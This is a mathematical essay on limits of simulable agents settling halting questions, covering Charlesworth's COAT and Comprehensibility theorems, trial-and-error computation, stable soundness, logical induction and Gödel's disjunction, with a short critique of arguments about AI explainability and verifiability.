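The two searchers fail in the same way on their own diagonal programs, but they are not equally reliable on other programs. If PA is sound, the PA searcher never gives a wrong answer, but the PA\* searcher gives one for the program that looks for a PA proof of 0 = 1. It answers "halts" because the extra axiom of PA\* states that this program halts, which gives it an immediate proof. The PA searcher gives no answer for this program as well.

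Other agents can settle the questions that the searchers leave unanswered. If PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent, an agent that searches for proofs in that system will prove that the PA searcher's D never halts. A cruder agent, which always answers "does not halt", is right about the diagonal programs of both searchers. It is wrong about its own diagonal program, which halts as soon as it has simulated that answer. For any halting question, some agent gives the right answer, because either the agent that always answers "halts" or the one that always answers "does not halt" happens to be right.

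### A question on which every wrong answer comes to light

Running D does not reveal the error of an agent that always answers "halts". Aaronson's consistent guessing problem, defined in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, leads to a variant in which every wrong answer is revealed. The problem concerns machines that print "yes" or "no" if they halt. A consistent guesser must always answer, and its answer must match the output if the machine halts. If the machine runs forever, either answer is acceptable.

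No program can do this, although it looks easier than the halting problem because a guesser never has to recognise that a program runs forever. Let C be a program that runs the guesser on C and prints the opposite "yes" or "no" answer. The guesser always answers, so C always halts, and the guesser is wrong about what C prints.

Aaronson derives Rosser's theorem from this. Suppose a consistent system that contains PA proved or refuted every statement of the form "this machine stops and prints 'yes'". An agent that searched for a proof or a refutation would always find one. It would also be right about every machine that stops, since PA can reproduce the finite run and a wrong answer would make the system inconsistent. The agent would therefore be a simulable consistent guesser, which is impossible. Aaronson notes that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook contains basically the same argument.

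Consistent guessers, like the function that settles every halting question, exist as mathematical functions, but no program can simulate them. According to *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, which credits an earlier proof to Andrew Drucker, no single program can solve the halting problem by consulting whichever consistent guesser it is given. So an agent may satisfy the first alternative of the COAT theorem and still be far from settling every halting question.

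### The construction gives the question but not the answer

A program can construct the question (e, e) from any simulator, but no program can always determine from the simulator whether D halts. Suppose one could. Given any program X, we could design an agent that responds to every question by running X and answers "does not halt" if X halts. If X runs forever, the agent never answers. This agent's D halts exactly if X halts. We could therefore use the supposed program to decide whether any program X halts, which the halting theorem rules out.

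We found the true claim for each of the four agents above by reasoning about that agent separately. The first two always answer, so we only had to work out their answers. For the searchers, we had to assume that PA is consistent. Without that assumption, we still know that the PA searcher fails to settle the question about its D, but not whether it gives no answer or a wrong one.

### What the proof uses

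The construction requires M to match the agent on only one question, (e, e). If M differed from the agent there, the agent could be right, because D does the opposite of what M answers. For example, if M answered "halts" and the agent answered "does not halt", D would loop forever, as the agent claims. Silence has to match too, because the agent succeeds if it answers "does not halt" where M is silent. If M instead answers "halts" where the agent is silent, D still loops forever and the agent still fails.

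The construction also needs a rule that only the agent's first answer to the question counts. Without this rule, the agent could answer "halts" and later "does not halt", get credit for whichever was true, and escape in the same way as the always-true agent.

The argument that one of the two claims is true relies on the fact that every program either halts or runs forever. The claims are sentences in the language of PA, read in the standard way, but the three cases for D do not use PA's axioms. We used those axioms only to show that the two searchers stay silent. As Charlesworth notes, the theorem does not depend on the Church–Turing thesis when stated for Turing machines. We need the thesis only to extend the result to every mechanical procedure.

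Charlesworth's 2016 statement of the theorem also includes a formal system F, which must contain PA and prove no false arithmetical statement. F is the standard for the proofs that agents may attach to their answers. But D uses only the last item in the answer, the agent's chosen claim, and behaves the same whether that claim follows a correct proof in F, a faulty one or nothing. The choice of F therefore doesn't affect whether the agent settles the question, and Charlesworth omits F from the 2019 statement.

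## Interpreting the result for a real agent

By the COAT theorem, every agent either is not simulable or fails to settle some two-choice halting question. Either alternative can hold for trivial reasons, even though both sound important.

### Agents that no program simulates

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin for each halting question and answers "halts" for heads and "does not halt" for tails. Only its first answer to each question counts, so the tosses determine a function. A program that simulates the agent must match infinitely many tosses, and any given program has probability zero of doing so. Since all programs can be listed, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is also zero. Almost certainly, then, no program can simulate the agent, although about half of its answers are wrong.

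The coin tosser has an even chance of settling each question, so there is no single question that it is certain to fail. But its chance of settling twenty different questions is less than one in a million, and its chance of settling every question is zero. So with probability 1, both alternatives of the theorem hold for it.

In 2019 Charlesworth discussed an AI system that uses pseudorandom numbers instead of truly random ones. A fixed calculation produces these numbers, so a program can reproduce the system's answers, and the system has no chance of settling the question about its own diagonal program. If a person's answers depended on true randomness in the brain that no such calculation could reproduce, that person would not be simulable. Charlesworth leaves open whether such people exist.

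An agent can also be impossible to simulate because of irrelevant details. Suppose it always chooses "halts" but puts a random number of meaningless lines before its choice. A simulator must output the same code number for each answer as the agent does, and that number depends on the meaningless lines, so almost certainly no program simulates this agent. But a program that always outputs "halts" predicts all its choices. The diagonal construction uses only the choices, so it still produces a question that the agent fails to settle.

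The function that settles every halting question is not simulable either. We can tell whether a non-simulable agent is more like that function or the coin tosser only by checking which questions it gets right.

### Agents that answer finitely many questions

A real person or computer answers only finitely many questions. A program can store these questions and their answers in a table, print the stored answer when given one of the questions, and run forever otherwise. So every such agent is simulable, whatever happens inside it. The agent also fails to settle infinitely many halting questions, because it never answers them. One of Charlesworth's examples is a rock, which a program with no output simulates perfectly.

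The diagonal construction adds little here. The machine E contains the table, so its code e is normally larger than any number in the table, and (e, e) is just another question that the agent never answered.

Charlesworth considers it an advantage that the theorem covers even agents that make only finitely many decisions, or none. In his own version, Gödel describes a mind that "infinitely surpasses" every machine, which seems to require infinitely many decisions. The theorem is more general without this requirement, but it is trivial for agents that give only finitely many answers.

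To get a more interesting result, we can ask what an agent would answer if it had unlimited time and memory, as the rules of Charlesworth's CHESS game assume. This is a different idealisation from assuming that the agent makes no mistakes. Its meaning is fairly clear for software, because the program's text determines what it would do with more memory. It is less clear for a person, because answering one question can affect the answer to the next, so the same person might produce different functions if the questions came in a different order. The theorem applies to each of these functions but does not determine which one represents the person.

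A group of people with a computer can count as one agent, and it may settle questions that the people could not settle alone. But a program that simulates only the people does not simulate the group, so the group's diagonal program differs from the people's. Charlesworth warns that if we count the computer as part of the agent when we apply a theorem, we must also count it as part of the agent in the conclusion.

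### Each agent has its own question

The order of "every" and "some" matters in the theorem:

- True: for every simulable agent, there is some halting question that it does not settle.
- False: there is some halting question that no simulable agent settles.

The false statement fails because, for any single question, either the agent that always answers yes or the agent that always answers no is right. A program can also be right about any finite list of questions. Ten questions, for example, have 1,024 possible tables of answers, and some program contains the correct one. A collection of questions must be infinite for every program to fail on at least one of them.

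Charlesworth makes a similar point about checking answers. If an answer is correct, a program that ignores its input and prints "Correct!" checks it correctly. Whether a program can do the checking matters only when there are many answers to check.

The question that an agent fails to settle may therefore be easy for others. For example, if an agent always answers "halts", anyone who reads its diagonal program can see that the program never halts.

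A lucky guess counts as settling a question, so success may mean very little. Failure is more informative because, as Charlesworth points out, an agent that does not choose the true claim has also not given a correct proof of it in that answer.

### What "absolute" truth means

The title of Charlesworth's 2016 article mentions "absolute" truth, which in Gödel's 1951 lecture means truth that depends on no further hypothesis. Such a truth can be easy to prove, like Charlesworth's example, 0 + 0 = 0. In geometry, by contrast, a mathematician asserts only that a theorem follows from the axioms. The true claim about a diagonal program is absolute because it also depends on no further hypothesis.

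In the same lecture, Gödel spoke of "absolutely unsolvable" problems, which no proof that the human mind can conceive would decide. The COAT theorem does not provide such problems, because the question that one agent fails to settle may have an easy proof that another can find. Its second alternative is therefore much weaker than Gödel's, but the theorem does not assume that the agent is consistent.

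### Asking about one claim at a time

An agent that fails to settle a two-choice question may still accept the true claim when asked about it alone, even if it does not accept every claim. Suppose an agent answers "halts" to every two-choice question but runs a test for simple loops when it receives a single claim. Its diagonal program D runs the simulator only on the two-choice question, gets the answer "halts" and enters a simple loop. When given each claim alone, the agent detects the loop, accepts "D never halts" and rejects "D halts". It is odd to say that this agent lacks full "mastery" of the truth about D, as Charlesworth puts it.

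One can reply that the agent must have a similar gap for single claims. We can build a new agent that asks the old one about "P halts" and "P never halts" separately, and chooses a claim only if the old agent accepts it and rejects the other. If a program simulates the old agent, another program simulates the new one, so the new agent has its own diagonal program. For that program, the old agent fails to accept the true claim or fails to reject the false one.

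So no simulable agent can tell the true claim from the false one for every program, even when we ask about each claim separately. But the program on which the agent fails can depend on how we ask, and it may answer correctly about that program if we ask in another way.

### The Comprehensibility Theorem

The COAT theorem is about an agent's answers. Charlesworth published an earlier, related result about an agent's proofs, the Comprehensibility Theorem, in 2006 and explained it at length in a 2014 article. Roughly, if an agent A can prove certain facts about when a program S answers correctly, then A can also prove that S lacks A's ability to settle halting questions.

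S is a program that receives two-choice halting questions. It may answer wrongly or stay silent, but any output must have the right form. A can be any agent that gives its proofs in a formal system F, where F contains PA and proves no false arithmetical statement. F must also have some extra true axioms about diagonal programs.

The theorem applies if A meets four requirements:

- Errors: for every program P, A proves either that S gives no wrong answer about P or that S gives one.
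- Answers: for every program P, if F can prove what S answers about P, A gives such a proof.
- Form: A proves that every output of S has the right form.
- Consequences: A can combine these proofs with the extra axioms, using up to three steps of the kind "if X, then Y; X; therefore Y", and give a proof of the resulting statement about S or P.

The conclusion is that, for some program P, A proves the true claim about whether P halts, and also proves that any answer S gives to that question is wrong.

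Let D be the diagonal program of S. The main extra axioms restate what we know about D, on the condition that S's outputs have the right form:

- If S answers the question about D, its answer is wrong.
- If S gives no wrong answer about D, then D never halts.
- If S gives a wrong answer about D and that answer is "halts", then D never halts.
- If S gives a wrong answer about D and that answer is "does not halt", then D halts.

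The proof takes D as the program P:

1. A proves that S's outputs have the right form. One step then gives a proof that any answer S gives about D is wrong.
2. A also proves either that S gives no wrong answer about D or that S gives one.
3. If A proves that there is no wrong answer, two steps give a proof that D never halts.
4. If A proves that there is a wrong answer, S really does answer, because F is sound. The answer comes from a finite run, so PA can prove what it is, and A gives such a proof. Three steps then give a proof of the opposite claim.

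In both cases A has proved the true claim about D, while S is wrong or silent.

The requirement about errors is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose S always answers "halts". S is wrong about P exactly when P never halts, so to meet the requirement, A would have to prove, for every program, whether it halts. No agent can do this if a computer can check F's proofs, because searching through those proofs would then solve the halting problem.

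The requirement is more reasonable for cautious software. Suppose S runs each program and answers "halts" only if the program halts. A single general argument proves that S never gives a wrong answer, and A can then prove that D never halts. The proof of the theorem uses the requirements only for D, so one could weaken them a good deal. Charlesworth notes that A needs to be correct about far less than the theorem requires.

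### Why a sound system does not make the agent infallible

F must be sound, but A can make mistakes. Charlesworth compares F to the rules of chess. The rules guarantee that no two pieces stand on the same square after a legal move, but a player can still try an illegal one. Similarly, F determines which proofs are correct, but A can still give faulty proofs or none. A mistake by A about some other program does not add a false axiom to F, so F stays consistent.

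F's proofs also need not be checkable by a computer. For example, F may have every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. Charlesworth allows this because otherwise the choice of F would settle in advance whether a machine can match every agent. If all agents had to give their proofs in one checkable system, a single program that lists the system's theorems would eventually prove everything that any agent could.

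Even so, the Comprehensibility Theorem assumes a lot about A. A may be wrong about everything else, but it must give correct proofs about S for all of the infinitely many programs P. An agent that gives only finitely many answers can't meet this requirement, so the theorem holds for it only because the "if" part is false. A version that required correct proofs only for D would avoid this problem.

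The proofs have to be formal because an informal version of the argument would be unsafe. Charlesworth first presents an informal version about human players, which concludes that people can make the required deduction because the reader has just followed it. Charlesworth then shows the danger with the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". If it were false, some human could correctly prove it, so it would be true. So it seems it must be true, but then we have just proved it, which makes it false. A formal proof in F avoids this contradiction because its definition is precise and does not mention human abilities.

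### Whether an agent can comprehend itself

Let S be a program that simulates A's answers to halting questions. If A met the four requirements, it would prove the true claim about D when asked, while S would answer wrongly or not at all. This is impossible because S gives the same answers as A, so no agent meets the four requirements for a program that simulates it.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in 1973 that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer by expressing it as an algorithm. Charlesworth's version, called Knuth's Thesis, is that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If no program simulates an agent, the thesis implies that nobody fully understands that agent. If some program does, the agent cannot make all the required deductions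 about that program, by the Comprehensibility Theorem.

The 2014 article takes no position on Knuth's Thesis, but in 2019 Charlesworth used Knuth's criterion with the COAT theorem and concluded that no entity can fully comprehend itself. Either no program simulates the entity, or the entity fails to settle a question about a variant of its own simulator.

Knuth's criterion for understanding seems too strict to me. Someone who knows that the coin tosser uses a fair coin for every answer appears to understand it completely, but by this criterion nobody does, because no program reproduces the tosses. A program that tossed its own coins would be a good model of the coin tosser, but it would give different answers.

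An agent that fails to settle a question about itself does not necessarily lack understanding. Suppose we ask someone "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and accept only "yes" or "no". Both answers are wrong, however well the person understands the situation. The question about D is similar because D does the opposite of what the agent answers.

The Comprehensibility Theorem partly avoids this objection because it concerns what an agent can prove. But an agent can still prove a lot about its own simulator. Suppose that set theory proves no false arithmetical statement, and that an agent uses only PA to answer halting questions but uses set theory to answer questions about whether programs make errors. The agent gives the same halting answers as the PA searcher, the program that looks for a PA proof that a given program halts or that it doesn't. Using set theory, the agent can prove that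 the PA searcher never gives a wrong answer. It can also meet the requirements about answers and form.

This agent fails only the requirement about consequences. To meet it, the agent would have to prove that D never halts when asked whether D halts, but it answers halting questions using only PA, which cannot prove this. If it switched to set theory for halting questions, the PA searcher would no longer simulate it. Under the theorem, an agent may still prove that its simulator is always right, but it cannot use everything it can prove about the simulator in its own halting answers. Calling this limit a failure of self-comprehension is a choice of wording that does not follow from the theorem.

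### Uses in writing on AI

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that humans will be unable to understand fully accurate explanations of some decisions by advanced AI systems. He cites the Comprehensibility Theorem in support and infers that a system could not explain itself if it did not comprehend itself.

The theorem gives little support to this argument. Yampolskiy quotes Charlesworth's claim that the theorem rules out self-comprehension, but he leaves out the words just before it, which make the claim depend on Knuth's Thesis. The theorem limits only what an agent can prove about its own simulator, so it does not limit what people can understand about a different system. If people can prove enough about a system's halting answers, the theorem implies that they can find a question on which they do better than the system. Charlesworth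 concludes more narrowly that a group of people could not master an understanding of an AI system that accurately simulates that group.

Yampolskiy has another argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Suppose a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, while one that lists every fact and weight is accurate, but a person would learn very little from it. This problem comes from size and complexity, so it would remain even if the network could settle every halting question.

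Panigrahy and Sharan's result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* is closer to Charlesworth's. They argue that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible under strict mathematical definitions. An accurate system never makes a false claim but may decline to answer, and trusting a system means assuming that it is accurate. The PA searcher illustrates how such a conflict can arise. Someone who assumes that the searcher is accurate can conclude that it never answers the question about D, and therefore that D never halts. The searcher cannot give this answer, but the person's advantage over it depends on the assumption being true.

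The order of "every" and "some" also matters for claims about verifying AI. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI systems as safe in a way that is infallible, complete and tractable. It relies partly on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

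Rice's theorem rules out a single verifier that works for all programs. It does not imply that there is a particular system whose safety nobody can prove, and the preprint itself allows for checking one fixed system in one finite configuration. The preprint's broader claim, that no algorithm can certify the safety of any system general enough to count as AGI, does not follow from the theorem. Suppose a system can run any program, but all its output has to pass through a simple filter that blocks a fixed list of messages. We can prove that the system never sends a listed message, even if we don't know what its programs will do. The preprint describes such containment methods as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, but this system loses only the ability to send the listed messages. The proof does not help if the list leaves out something dangerous.

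## Letting the agent revise its answers or give probabilities

The COAT theorem counts only an agent's first answer to each question. If later answers can replace earlier ones, a very simple procedure ends up right about every program P:

1. Answer "does not halt".
2. Run P one step at a time.
3. If P stops, change the answer to "halts" and keep it.

If P runs forever, the answer is right from the start and never changes. If P stops after k steps, the answer is wrong until then and right afterwards. So the procedure changes its answer at most once for any program.

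The drawback is that nobody can tell, in general, whether the current answer is final. "Halts" is always final, but if the answer is still "does not halt" after a million steps, P might still halt on the next step. A program that could always tell whether "does not halt" was final would solve the halting problem.

A diagonal program cannot defeat this procedure. Suppose D does the opposite of the procedure's first answer, which is always "does not halt". Then D halts, and the procedure changes its answer to "halts". To make the final answer wrong, D would have to determine which answer is final. While the answer is "does not halt", D can either halt, which makes the procedure change its answer, or run forever, which makes the answer right.

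### Computation by trial and error

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what becomes decidable if a procedure may change its answer any finite number of times and need not signal when it has finished. He described such questions as decidable by "empirical" means. If we always assume that the latest answer is correct, we make finitely many mistakes and eventually get the right answer, but we are never sure that we have it. E. Mark Gold's *Limiting Recursion*, in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, is on the same idea.

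Putnam also counted how many times a procedure has to change its answer. The halting question needs one change, and "P halts and Q does not" needs up to two. For the second question, the procedure starts with "no", changes to "yes" if P halts while Q is still running, and goes back to "no" if Q later halts. Putnam proved that a question can be answered with some fixed number of changes exactly when it is a fixed combination of halting questions using "and", "or" and "not".

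Other questions can require any number of changes. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the programs on a list of m halt. A procedure can start with "no" and change its answer whenever another program on the list halts, so it needs at most m changes. No procedure can answer correctly for every such list with fewer changes. For any procedure, we can write m programs that simulate its answers about their own list. Whenever the procedure gives the answer that is currently correct, one more of the programs halts and makes that answer wrong. The procedure must therefore change its answer at least m times to end with the correct one.

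If there is no fixed limit on the number of changes, trial and error decides exactly the questions that a program with a halting oracle can decide. This follows from two simulations:

- With an oracle, we can find the final answer of a trial-and-error procedure. We ask whether the answer ever changes after step 1, then after step 2, and so on, until the oracle replies that it doesn't. Each of these is a halting question, about a program that waits for the next change.
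- Without an oracle, we can replace its replies with the current answers of the simple procedure above, and repeat the whole calculation as those answers change. The correct calculation consults the oracle only finitely often, so all the replies it needs are eventually right.

### Programs that halt on every input

Some questions defeat even unlimited revision. No trial-and-error procedure is eventually right, for every program, about whether it halts on every input.

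Suppose T is such a procedure. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program E that takes a number n, simulates T's answers about E itself, and halts when it finds the answer "no" at step n or later. There are three possibilities:

- T settles on "yes". Then "no" never appears after a certain step, so E runs forever on every larger n. The answer is wrong.
- T settles on "no". Then E finds a "no" for every n, so it halts on every input. This answer is wrong too.
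- T keeps changing its answer and never settles.

The twin prime conjecture has this form. Consider a program that takes a number n and searches for a pair of primes beyond n that differ by 2. It halts on every input if and only if the conjecture is true. If an agent answers "no" during each search and briefly "yes" whenever it finds another pair, its answer never stops changing if the conjecture is true. Some other procedure does settle on the right answer to this particular conjecture, because either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" is correct. But no single procedure settles on the right answer to every question of this form.

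### Stable soundness

The same approach applies to an agent that asserts arithmetical sentences and sometimes withdraws them. Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Sound Turing Machines*, represents the agent as a machine that prints a sequence of sentences, each with a plus sign if the agent asserts it or a minus sign if not. A sentence is stable if the machine prints it with a plus at some point and never prints it with a minus after that. The machine is stably sound if every stable sentence is true. It can assert any number of falsehoods, provided that it never asserts one without later withdrawing it. Savelyev wanted the definition to reflect how science progresses.

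He proves that no machine has all three of these properties:

- A program can reproduce its output.
- It is stably sound.
- Every true sentence of arithmetic is stable.

If we replace "stably sound" with "sound", this becomes a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. True non-halting claims are enough to prove that form but not the stably sound one, because a machine can assert "P never halts" for every program P and withdraw the claim if P halts. Its stable sentences are then exactly the true non-halting claims.

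We can add these provisional claims to PA and withdraw a theorem whenever its proof relies on a claim that has failed. If PA is sound, the stable sentences are those provable from PA together with all true non-halting claims. A program can produce exactly these sentences if it may withdraw earlier ones, but not otherwise. Turing's sequences of added axioms also prove them, but only by using notations that no program can check.

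A false axiom can make this method produce contradictions. Savelyev shows that a similar extension stays consistent if the starting system is 1-consistent, which for systems containing PA is equivalent to being sound for halting claims. Ordinary consistency is not enough. Suppose PA is consistent, and let PA\* be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA\* is then also consistent, but it proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, so that claim is permanent. The provisional claim that the search never halts is never withdrawn either, so the stable sentences contradict each other.

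Savelyev's theorem follows from the result about programs that halt on every input. Suppose a machine had all three properties. For any program, either "it halts on every input" or its negation is true, so only the true one is stable. At each step, we could choose whichever of the two the machine had asserted for longer without withdrawing it. Our choice would eventually settle on the truth for every program, which is impossible.

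Savelyev's own proof constructs a particular sentence. Say that a program accepts a piece of code if, when given that code and a step number, it returns plus at every step from some point on. For any program X, let A(X) be the sentence "X always returns plus or minus, and X does not accept its own code". Suppose a program T always returns plus or minus and simulates the agent, meaning that T accepts the code of X if and only if the agent eventually asserts A(X) and never retracts it.

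- If the agent ends up asserting A(T), then T accepts its own code, so A(T) is false.
- If not, then T does not accept its own code, so A(T) is true and the agent misses it.

This argument needs stable soundness only for A(T). As with the diagonal program for first answers, the agent can be wrong about everything else.

In *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, Savelyev (2022) later claimed versions of both incompleteness theorems for systems that can withdraw sentences. In December 2024 he replaced that preprint with an empty file, commenting that the framework "currently has gaps" and promising a repaired version. He posted the repaired version the next day as *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (Savelyev, 2024). It replaces the usual diagonal lemma with a more direct construction and produces an explicit unprovable sentence. The two short arguments above do not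 depend on either framework.

### Prices for mathematical claims

An agent can also give each claim a probability and adjust it over time, instead of switching between two answers. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. So even before anyone had calculated the digit, we would have to be as sure of it as we are that 1 + 1 = 2.

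*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. On each day n, every sentence has a price between $0 and $1, and a share in it pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow program lists the theorems of PA. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices that a fast program can carry out, where "fast" means that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

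A logical inductor is any sequence of market prices that meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. To find these possible gains and losses, we value the trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor.

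They prove that the prices converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that PA refutes. An inductor also learns useful statistics while its prices are still converging. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

### What a logical inductor learns about halting

Suppose a fast program lists programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, all of which halt. Then the price of "Pn halts" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if these programs run for far longer than n steps. To see why, suppose this price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until PA proves the halting claim, collect $1 and buy again on a later day when the price is below 90 cents. Every share would eventually pay, because PA proves every true halting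 claim. The trader would never risk more than 90 cents and would make at least 10 cents each time, so its profit would grow without limit.

If PA proves that every program on the list runs forever, the price of "Pn halts" on day n approaches 0 for the same reason. If they all run forever but PA does not prove this, the price of "Pn halts within f(n) steps" on day n still approaches 0 for any computable function f. This is true even if f(n) is a tower of n twos, which soon becomes more steps than anyone could run.

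There are similar theorems about consistency. If PA is consistent, the probability that the inductor gives on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. The same is true of ZFC, if it is consistent, although PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent. PA only needs to prove each finite statement, which it can do by checking every proof within the length limit. If a fast program lists formal systems that are all inconsistent, the inductor also learns that they are inconsistent, because each search for a contradiction halts.

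These theorems do not protect an inductor from false axioms. An inductor built for PA\* instead of PA also learns that PA has no contradiction within f(n) symbols, because PA\* proves every such statement. But "PA is inconsistent" is an axiom of PA\*, so the price of that sentence converges to $1.

### Statements that PA leaves undecided

If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell to $0, a trader could buy one share when it was below 50 cents, another when it was below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total and end up with an unlimited number of shares. Because PA never refutes the sentence, on every day there is some way of assigning truth values that makes the sentence true, in which case all the shares pay. The trader would therefore exploit the market.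 If the price rose to $1, a trader could do the same with shares in the negation.

So if PA is consistent, the price of "the search for a contradiction in PA halts" never falls to 0, although for any particular step, the price of "the search halts by that step" does. The trader who buys shares in the first claim profits only on paper, because the claim is false and the shares never pay. The criterion still counts this profit, since PA's theorems do not rule out that the shares will pay.

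The remaining doubt can be very large. If PA is sound, then for every logical inductor for PA and every percentage below 100, some program runs forever even though the inductor assigns it a limiting probability of halting above that percentage. We can show this by adapting Aaronson's consistent guessing argument to machines with a halting oracle.

Suppose first that no program that runs forever has a limiting halting probability above 10%.

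1. If we run several such programs side by side until one of them halts, we get another program that runs forever. So the inductor gives at least 90% to the claim that none of them halts, however many there are.
2. Take a machine that can consult a halting oracle and prints "yes" or "no" if it stops. Its run uses finitely many of the oracle's replies. From the corresponding halting and non-halting claims, PA can prove what the machine prints. So the limiting probability that it prints "yes" is at least 90% if it does, and at most 10% if it prints "no".
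3. A program can compute the inductor's prices for each day, so another machine with a halting oracle can calculate their limits as accurately as we like. That machine could guess "yes" whenever the limit is close to or above 50% and "no" otherwise, and it would be right about every machine that stops.
4. But then we could write a machine that asks this guesser about itself and prints the opposite. The guesser would be wrong, which is a contradiction.

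The same argument excludes any higher ceiling. If the ceiling were 60%, we could choose a program X that runs forever but has a limiting halting probability of at least 56%. For any other program Y that runs forever, the probability that at least one of the two halts is at most 60%, so the probability that Y halts but X does not is at most 4%. The probability that X does not halt is at least 40%. So if we assume that X never halts, the probability that Y halts is at most 4/40, or 10%. We can then repeat the four steps with these conditional probabilities.

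An agent that accepts a halting claim once its probability stays above 99% will therefore accept some false claims and never withdraw them. The simple procedure that answers "does not halt" until it sees the program stop does better in this respect, because it eventually sees every halting program stop. The inductor has to keep its probabilities consistent across all sentences of arithmetic, including ones much more complicated than halting claims, and it provably cannot also be nearly certain of every true non-halting claim.

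### An agent that has to act

Revision is most useful when an agent can undo its actions. For example, an agent can keep a computer reserved for a program while its answer is "halts eventually", and release the computer if the answer changes. For irreversible actions, the agent needs a rule for when to stop waiting and act. If a program can carry out that rule, a program can also compute the answer on which the agent acts. Because this is again a single answer, the diagonal construction produces a program for which the agent acts on a wrong answer or never acts.

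An agent that gives probabilities still faces this problem, but it can respond with a probability near 50%. For each n, let Dn be a program that calculates the price of "Dn halts" on day n, then halts if the price is below 50 cents and runs forever otherwise. Any agent that answers "halts" exactly when the price is at least 50 cents is wrong about all of these programs. A theorem in *Logical Induction* about paradoxical sentences of this type implies that the price of "Dn halts" on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If it were below 45 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by buying on those days, because all those programs halt. If it were above 55 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling.

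The inductor learns that it cannot predict in time whether the programs Dn halt. An agent can use that information if it may decline to choose or make a small bet at near-even odds, but an agent that must answer "halts" or "does not halt" is still wrong each time. The inductor's probability that Dn halts can become accurate later, because once the calculation for day n is complete, PA proves whether Dn halts.

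Many decisions depend only on whether a program will halt by some deadline. Someone who has reserved a computer for a year does not need to know whether a calculation would finish after ten thousand years. PA can settle any question with a deadline by a finite check, so permanent doubt about undecided sentences does not affect such questions. When the check would take too long, an inductor can help if the program belongs to a pattern the inductor has learned.

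But the agent cannot tell from the theorems when a price has become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how quickly the prices improve, and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. The algorithm also does not choose which questions to think about. An agent with an urgent question about one program could follow the algorithm correctly and still have a badly wrong probability when it has to act.

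## Judging arguments about human minds

Several well-known arguments use the incompleteness theorems to compare people with machines. They put a person in place of the proof system or agent, and most of the disagreement is about what they assume about that person. Three questions bring out these assumptions:

- What is the mind supposed to be? It might be one person's actual answers, everything that an idealised person could ever prove, or everything that all mathematicians could prove together.
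- What is the mind supposed to know about itself? It might know, for example, that it makes no mistakes, or which program matches it.
- Is it enough for the mind to be consistent, or does it also have to know that it is?

### Turing on infallible machines

In a 1947 lecture that Charlesworth quotes, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems come close to showing this, but that they do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to be infallible. His reasoning was roughly this:

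1. No machine answers every halting question correctly.
2. So a machine that must never be wrong has to leave some of these questions unanswered.
3. The theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it may make mistakes. (Disputed.)

The argument concerns ordinary machines, which need not know anything about themselves or even be consistent. Charlesworth takes the remark as a sign that Turing did not have in mind a theorem about fallible machines, such as the COAT theorem.

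But this does not refute step 3, which is about how much a machine can do. An agent that always answers "halts" and an excellent theorem prover both fail on their own diagonal programs, so we can infer little about intelligence from this failure. Allowing mistakes also has an advantage, because a machine that guesses can be right about a program that a more careful machine has to leave undecided.

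### Gödel's disjunction

In his 1951 lecture, Gödel considered an idealised mind. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that this mind has none of the limitations and defects of actual people. A statement is absolutely provable if the idealised mind could prove it by any means. The argument can be put as follows:

1. Every absolutely provable statement is true. (Disputed.)
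2. Suppose a program lists exactly the arithmetical statements that are absolutely provable.
3. These statements form a sound formal system that contains PA.
4. By the first incompleteness theorem, the system does not prove some true statement A.
5. The system does not prove "not A" either, because "not A" is false.
6. So the mind can neither prove nor refute A.

Gödel concluded that either no program matches the mind in this way, or there are arithmetical problems the mind can never solve, or both.

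Charlesworth objects mainly to step 1, because actual people contradict themselves. One can reply that the argument is about an idealised mind, but then it is unclear what it shows about real people.

Step 1 can be weakened to require only that the mind's theorems are consistent, provided they contain PA and everything that follows from them by logic. A can then be the claim that Rosser's program R never halts, which a consistent system neither proves nor refutes. The mind does not have to know that it is consistent.

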